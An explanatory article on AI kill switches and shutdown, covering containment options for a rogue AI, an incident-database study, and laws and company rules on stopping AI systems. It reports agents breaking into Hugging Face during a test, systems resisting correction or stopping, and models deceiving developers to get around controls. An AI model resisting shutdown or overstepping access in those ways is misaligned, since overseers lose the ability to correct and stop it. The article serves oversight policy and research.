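Shutting down the Internet would do less damage, but its design makes this very difficult. The United States might try to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the system's central servers are headquartered in US territory. But many other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and software can use the numerical addresses without the names. Stopping the companies that route traffic would mean controlling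 many firms outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the network would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and some traffic would still get through on private cables and satellites. Any of these measures would at best contain the AI. People would then have to remove it from every infected machine without using the Internet to coordinate.

Vermeer's remaining option is to release other AI programs. Some would use up the computing power that the rogue system needs, and others would find and delete the system. He regards these programs as speculative, and they could get out of control themselves.

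Vermeer concludes that none of the existing options is likely to be reliable, so governments should plan together and focus on preventing such a situation. He told Vox that people often propose "wild options" as if they were viable. His analysis is preliminary, and much of it depends on how clever he assumes the AI to be. A system that couldn't work around a missing domain name server would be much easier to contain. He also told Hall that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. Hugging Face's response in July is a good example.

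### A system that essential services depend on

Suppose a city's hospitals all use one AI service to decide which emergency patients to treat first. The service's operator could stop it in seconds, but the patients would suffer most of the harm.

Papernot expects this problem to grow as businesses and public institutions rely on AI for more of their work. Cutting off its computing power would stop all of that work too, and he calls the costs "enormous". The Indian Express adds that power grids and financial systems are closely interconnected, so an abrupt shutdown could cause disruption well beyond the service being shut down.

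Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, thinks talk of a kill switch misleads people by encouraging them to imagine a machine with a will of its own, when the more concrete risk is their growing dependence on AI. Samuel Butler's Erewhonians had also grown dependent on their machines. Ganascia is right that people can become dependent on a machine that never rebels, but the two risks can also make each other worse. The more a city relies on a system, the longer people will hesitate to stop it when it goes wrong.

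Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, finds it "reductive" to speak of a single switch because so many technologies are now connected to one another. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School would replace the single switch with a range of actions that stop a system, isolate it or safely reduce what it does. He says that companies must decide beforehand how they will respond, and that they "have no prayer" without the right policies.

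The hospitals could prepare by keeping staff who can sort patients without the AI and by practising the changeover. That costs money every year, even if nobody has to stop the service. Aviation provides an encouraging precedent. In 2019, after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence. The grounding was expensive, but airlines had other kinds of aircraft to fly.

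### What happened in some 1,400 incidents

Perez has tried to measure how often people stop a harmful AI system, and what is missing when they don't. The October 2026 version of his study uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Of its 1,480 incidents up to May 2026, he used 80 to develop his method and examined the other 1,400.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified every incident. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system (if anything did), and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance, and decided the disputed cases involving physical harm or autonomous systems himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213.

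In 972 of those, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. When something did, it was usually an institution:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cutoff in the system itself | 32 |

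The 80% figure doesn't mean 80% of harmful AI systems keep running unchecked. Perez didn't count it as a stop if a company withdrew a system after the harm was complete. Cases where somebody stops a system before it does any harm are also less likely to get into a database of harms.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible only in principle. Perez counts 506 of these as legal or institutional gaps, in which the technical means existed but nobody had clear authority to use them or make others use them. One was COMPAS, which American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution had the job of reviewing or withdrawing it. In the other 126, the technology was missing. For example, in 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a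 white trailer that its cameras couldn't distinguish from the bright sky, and nothing in the car could recognise the danger in time.

The balance depends heavily on the kind of incident:

| Kind of incident | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
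| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System that doesn't act on its own | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| System that acts largely on its own | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The first four rows and the last three divide the same 632 incidents in two ways. For robots, vehicles and software agents, the systems most like those in the rest of the off-switch literature, engineers usually still had to build a way to stop them. Someone who reads only the overall total might miss this and conclude that AI mostly needs better rules about who can stop it. However, the last row contains only 35 incidents. Of the 30 that lacked the technology to stop the system, half involved vehicles and only six involved software agents.

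The division between law and technology is also the least reliable part of the study. The two models' answers matched in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez gives no agreement figure for whether authority or technology was missing. He also chose to count deepfakes and similar platform content as legal gaps, although he accepts that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance. If all 236 informational cases in the authority column moved to the technology column, the overall share missing authority would fall from 80% to 43%.

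Two language models can agree and both be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed and corrected five. He had picked difficult and important cases, so the error rate for the whole study may well be lower. The finding that most incidents had no stop is more reliable. It holds when he counts only the incidents on which the models agreed, and the share with no stop rises to about 86% if he resolves the disputed cases the other way.

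Perez classified no incident as impossible in principle to stop, but he counted a stop as possible even if someone would first have had to invent the technology for it, as with the Tesla.

He classed only two incidents as a system resisting a stop. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is a clear example of a machine working out that it should avoid shutdown. However, the data end before the Hugging Face intrusion, and most of the incidents involve systems that couldn't have acted to protect themselves.

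### Would anyone press the button?

Vermeer thinks companies have little reason to use an off-switch even if they have one. Shutting down a data centre stops everything running there, so the company loses business and may face claims from its customers. He told USA Today that using the switch may never be rational for a company if nobody can hold it liable for the harm it fails to prevent.

Suppose a warning gives a company reason to think there is a 5% chance that its agent is about to do $1 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $50 million, so if a shutdown costs $10 million, the company should clearly stop the agent. But if it would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss from carrying on is $5 million, so it saves money by ignoring the warning. It has a financial reason to stop the agent only if it would have to pay for more than a fifth of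 the damage.

Perez's figures provide some evidence to the contrary, since private decisions were the most common kind of stop. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it began posting racist messages, and Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. But in both cases the harm was already public, and carrying on would have damaged the company's reputation. The decision is much harder when a company has only an uncertain warning of future harm. Nitzberg points out that people may have to decide before they have all the information.

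Governments have more reason to care about harm to the public, but Vermeer doubts that officials would use the switch well. Whoever uses it needs to act quickly and be fairly sure that a shutdown is necessary, which he thinks is harder for a government than for the company operating the model. The June directive showed that a government can get a model switched off within hours, but people still dispute whether the government had good enough reasons.

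## How did researchers respond when laws began to ask for a kill switch?

Researchers have disagreed sharply over how to write laws that give somebody the duty or power to stop AI systems, mostly over which models the laws should cover and who should decide to stop a system. Nearly all the resulting texts provide for a means of stopping a system, but few address systems that resist being stopped, which is the problem that Soares, Orseau, Thornley and others set out to solve.

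### From "kill switches" to a "stop" button

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution asking the European Commission to propose liability rules for robots. A model licence attached to the resolution called on designers to include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" consistent with reasonable design objectives. The resolution also treated Asimov's laws as addressed to the people who design, make and operate robots, on the grounds that the laws can't be converted into machine code. The next year more than 150 experts signed an open letter of protest, but they objected to a different passage, which raised the idea of legal personhood for the most sophisticated robots.

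The EU's AI Act of 2024 went further. Article 14 requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to ensure that the people who oversee it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state." Perez points out that no public authority may press the button, and that the Act never defines a safe state. Soares and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2015, when they asked what shutdown should mean for an agent halfway through constructing a building.

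For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Act instead lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Such provisions are rare. Perez examined 40 laws, standards, international agreements and company frameworks on AI, and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU's Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws, one Vietnamese law and one Californian one. He says his list is probably incomplete. He also interprets "stopping" broadly. The Californian law requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The Chinese measures let regulators suspend a service, mainly to control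 content.

Only the EU, Korean and Vietnamese texts provide a way to stop a system that is running. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can ask a company to activate an emergency shutdown when lives are in imminent danger, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that a power spread across the government would work in an emergency. He thinks Vietnam's law divides the responsibilities most completely. Under that law, companies must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and government agencies can order a suspension or recall.

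### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. Some news reports inaccurately described this as an agreement to a kill switch.

The Seoul promise is a voluntary commitment not to deploy a model that crosses certain thresholds, which the companies set themselves. It does nothing about models that customers are already using, so a company could keep the promise and still have no idea how to halt an agent that had gone wrong. The promise was easy to mistake for a kill switch because both measures end with a model that isn't running.

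### The dispute over SB 1047

California came close to requiring an actual off-switch later that year. SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to have the capability "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model's training, the model itself, and any derivatives (modified versions) they controlled. They would also have had to state in advance when they would use it, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez credits the bill as the first proposal to recognise that a shutdown can itself do harm.

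AI researchers took much the same sides as when they debated on Facebook in 2019. Russell, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, supported the bill and called it the bare minimum. LeCun opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Andrew Ng, who argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful applications instead of a general-purpose technology. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Anthropic, after getting some amendments, judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. More than 100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in favour of the bill.

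The shutdown requirement was most contentious for openly released models. Li warned that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if its developer might have to delete it. For example, a hospital might download a model and adapt it to read X-rays. If the original developer had to keep a switch that could shut down the hospital's copy, the hospital would be unwise to rely on the model, and the developer would have no obvious way to build such a switch.

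The final wording largely answers this objection. The hospital controls its own copy, so the developer would have had no duty to be able to shut that copy down. Critics still had a reasonable worry that the developer would be answerable for copies it couldn't stop, because it would have had to take care that its model didn't contribute to catastrophic harm after release. Supporters could reply that developers should take more care before releasing a model that nobody can withdraw.

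But the wording that protected open models also made the switch useless for the copies that are hardest to stop. The bill partly addressed this by also requiring operators of large computing clusters to have a shutdown capability. If the hospital had rented such a cluster to run its copy, the operator might have been able to turn it off, but nobody could have done so if the copy ran on the hospital's own machines.

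Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than their use, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked Li and others to advise on a replacement. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents, but gives nobody the power to stop a model.

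### What developers wrote for themselves

AI companies have dealt with shutdown in safety frameworks, which set out when a company will hold a model back, and in behaviour rules, which describe how the company wants its models to act.

In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework to cover misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations." The change brought the concern of the 2015 paper on corrigibility into a large company's official policy, but it did not lead to a policy on off-switches. Perez reports that the April 2026 version has no provision for a model that is already running, and that its only response to an unacceptable remaining risk is to withhold the model from deployment.

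He finds the same gap at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's policy commits it to delay development and deployment in some circumstances. OpenAI's policy commits it to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its Critical level until the company has specified suitable safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its model Astra, then in development, had reached that level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and kept developing the model under isolation. That may have been a sensible precaution, but a reader of the policy might have expected all development to stop.

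The behaviour rules come much closer to the research problem. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models to adopt goals of their own, such as "evading shutdown", self-preservation or gathering resources. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct it, retrain it or shut it down. Claude may object openly but may not resist through deception or sabotage.

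These rules differ on the case described by the argument from instrumental goals, in which a system resists shutdown to achieve some other goal. OpenAI's rule is aimed at a model that treats staying on as a goal in itself. The cleaning robot disables its switch only to do its assigned job, so other parts of the Model Spec would have to stop it. Anthropic's rule covers the robot directly because it forbids undermining a shutdown whatever the motive. Anthropic says it can't yet verify whether training has given a model good values, so it wants the model to accept correction even when that conflicts with the model's own values. This is similar to Carey's reason for wanting a shutdown button that works when the rest of the design has failed.

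A written rule describes only what a company is trying to train its models to do. Models from both companies sometimes failed to stop in the tests by Biyani and colleagues.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill's official purpose is to require certain companies to "maintain a technical capability with respect to shutting down certain technology" (U.S. Congress, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). Lieu warned that AI systems can "even resist human intervention" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*).

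The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earn their operator at least $500 million a year. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the operator would have to be able to do any of the following:

- stop the model from processing new requests
- cut off users or block suspicious accounts
- reduce the system's computing power
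- disable a single capability
- shut the model down completely.

After a serious incident, the secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to use these measures in proportion to the danger. The company would carry out the order itself, keep the model's weights and records, and confirm that the measures had worked. It might also have to move its customers to a backup system or an earlier model, which would help a hospital that depended on the service.

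To be covered by the bill, an operator must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or a programming interface. A company that only publishes its model's weights therefore appears to be exempt, which avoids the dispute over such models that SB 1047 caused. Lieu has argued that closed models are already dangerous. He told CNBC in August that advanced "closed-weight models" were hacking other companies without authorisation (Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

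The bill's fines also bear on Vermeer's doubt that a company would ever find it worthwhile to use its switch. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the maximum fine is more than 14 times what it would gain by carrying on. For a company earning $50 billion a year this way, the same fine is only about 15% of daily revenue. The large fine applies only after an order arrives, so it gives a company little reason to act earlier on warning signs it finds itself.

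The bill may not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents began their break-in during an internal test, using an unreleased model. There is a good case for some exclusion of this kind, because experimenters deliberately put models in situations where they may resist, and they would run fewer such tests if each bad result counted as an emergency. But the bill would be better if the exclusion ended once the agents entered another company's servers, since the incident is then no longer only a test.

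### Support, objections and a blocked vote

The bill has the support of several organisations that campaign on AI risk, including the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law in time to stop a cyberattack. He accepted that companies sometimes need to shut down their own systems, but he worried that a legal minimum would become "a false baseline of safety", with companies doing no more than the government required.

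Thierer's point about speed is strong. In July, Hugging Face had dealt with the intrusion before OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own, so the government would not have known which company to send an order to. His other point depends on what companies would do without the law. If they are already competing to build reliable off-switches, a minimum standard might weaken that competition. Perez's finding that no leading company's framework requires an off-switch suggests that there is little such competition.

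Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reached a more constructive version of the same conclusion. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and three colleagues (2026) explain that a switch can sit at many levels, from a single chip to a whole data centre, and from one blocked network address to many disconnected ones. Each level has an owner who can operate the switch and who may not be the model's developer. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a criminal who is misusing a commercial model, while an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing may require several broader and more disruptive measures at once. Anyone who issues an order therefore needs to know where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive measure that would end it, who controls that measure, and how to check that it has worked.

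Perez criticises existing laws on similar grounds. An agent can be halted at the model, at its connections to tools, at the servers running its program or its model, at the chips, or at the power supply. No law he examined provides for a halt at several of these points at once, and none in force covers the servers, the chips or the power. He proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each point, emergency powers that extend to the infrastructure, access for regulators and independent evaluators to the evidence they need, and plans for when a stop fails.

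Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, are more worried about who would control the switch. They complain that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use it, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The complaint seems fairer to some proposals than to others. The AI Kill Switch Act names an official and lists triggers, including at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended behaviour. Another trigger, a system pursuing a goal its developer never intended, is much vaguer and, read literally, could describe a chatbot that has learned to flatter its users.

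A rival Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would leave the decision with the companies. Its sponsor, John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to fast-track it on September 16, but Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay. Paul's example is a good argument for thresholds like those in Lieu's bill, which would exempt nearly all medical software.

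Two days earlier, the idea had received unexpected support from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who told the BBC that mandatory kill switches were something society "might want to eventually pass rules around", as *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* reports. He did not commit to supporting any particular law. On the same day, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported that the British government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The headline quotes a warning that super intelligences "created in the US" would steamroll people anyway. This is a real difficulty for any country acting alone, since a switch in Britain can't turn off a data centre in Texas, but it is a weaker reason for having no switch on systems that run in Britain.

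In late November, Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected to their fourth-ranking post on November 18, wanted the House to pass it before the session ended in early January. "This is a common sense idea," he told Bloomberg Government, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### California tries again

On September 18, 2026, Newsom signed an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order gave state officials until November 16 to recommend changes to California law (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). It doesn't require any company to install a switch. Newsom admitted that "kill switch" "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to" (The Tribune, *California Governor issues Executive Order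 to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*).

The order asks for advice on whether companies should have to build a switch, and whether one would be technically feasible and effective. An independent organisation would keep checking that the switch worked, which SB 1047's shutdown clause did not require. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists three other proposals: independent verifiers would work inside the companies' laboratories, outside experts would check the safety documents that companies file, and companies would have to report loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

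*Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) names the four advisers Newsom announced on September 23. Jason Goldman was the first White House chief digital officer, Alondra Nelson once led the White House science office, and Rob Reich advised the US AI Safety Institute. The fourth, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, studies AI alignment and has written about it with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which links the panel directly to research on the off-switch game. Goldman raised the problem of who verifies a company's safety claims, including its claim that it can shut a model down.

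### What the rules do about an agent that resists

Resistance to shutdown does appear in some of these texts, though seldom as something that a developer has to prevent:

| Text | Status | Treatment of a system that resists |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | An explanatory recital calls for built-in constraints that the system can't override |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary | Treats losing the ability to shut down a model as a risk for developers to manage |
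| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Law; New York's takes effect in January 2027 | Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | The shutdown duty doesn't mention it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Sabotaging a shutdown instruction can lead to an emergency order |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's behaviour rules | Company policy | Models must not evade or undermine shutdown |

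The reporting duty in California and New York excludes behaviour that a test was designed to bring out. Almost all the published evidence of shutdown resistance comes from such tests, so developers would have had to report very little of it. The duty would cover a model that resisted shutdown in ordinary use, which is the case that matters most, but developers could report this only if somebody noticed, and a model that successfully deceived its developer would go unreported.

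Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a system that has sabotaged an order to stop can trigger another order to stop. This is circular, but the second order could help because it could rely on a different measure. A model that has disabled a shutdown script may be unable to stop its developer from cutting its computing power. The bill's list of measures therefore offers some protection against resistance, as long as the system can't tamper with all of them. The EU's recital states that condition in general terms, but a recital only guides how the law is interpreted and creates no duty.

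None of these laws or bills requires that an agent have no incentive to resist shutdown, as the designs of Thornley, Hudson and Nayebi are meant to ensure. That is probably wise for now, because researchers have tested those designs mainly on simple agents and small models, and a legislature can't usefully require a method that nobody has shown to work on a large model. Although regulators can inspect a power supply, they have no reliable way to check what a model would do to prevent a shutdown.

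California's proposal for continuing checks could narrow that gap without requiring a particular design. A verifier who only presses the switch on a well-behaved model learns that the shutdown mechanism works. A more informative test would give the model a job that the shutdown would interrupt, access to some of the tools it has in real use, and a possible way around the switch, then observe what it does. Biyani and colleagues want to test switches against models deliberately trained to have bad goals. A switch that still worked against those models would be considerably more useful than one tested only on a cooperative model.
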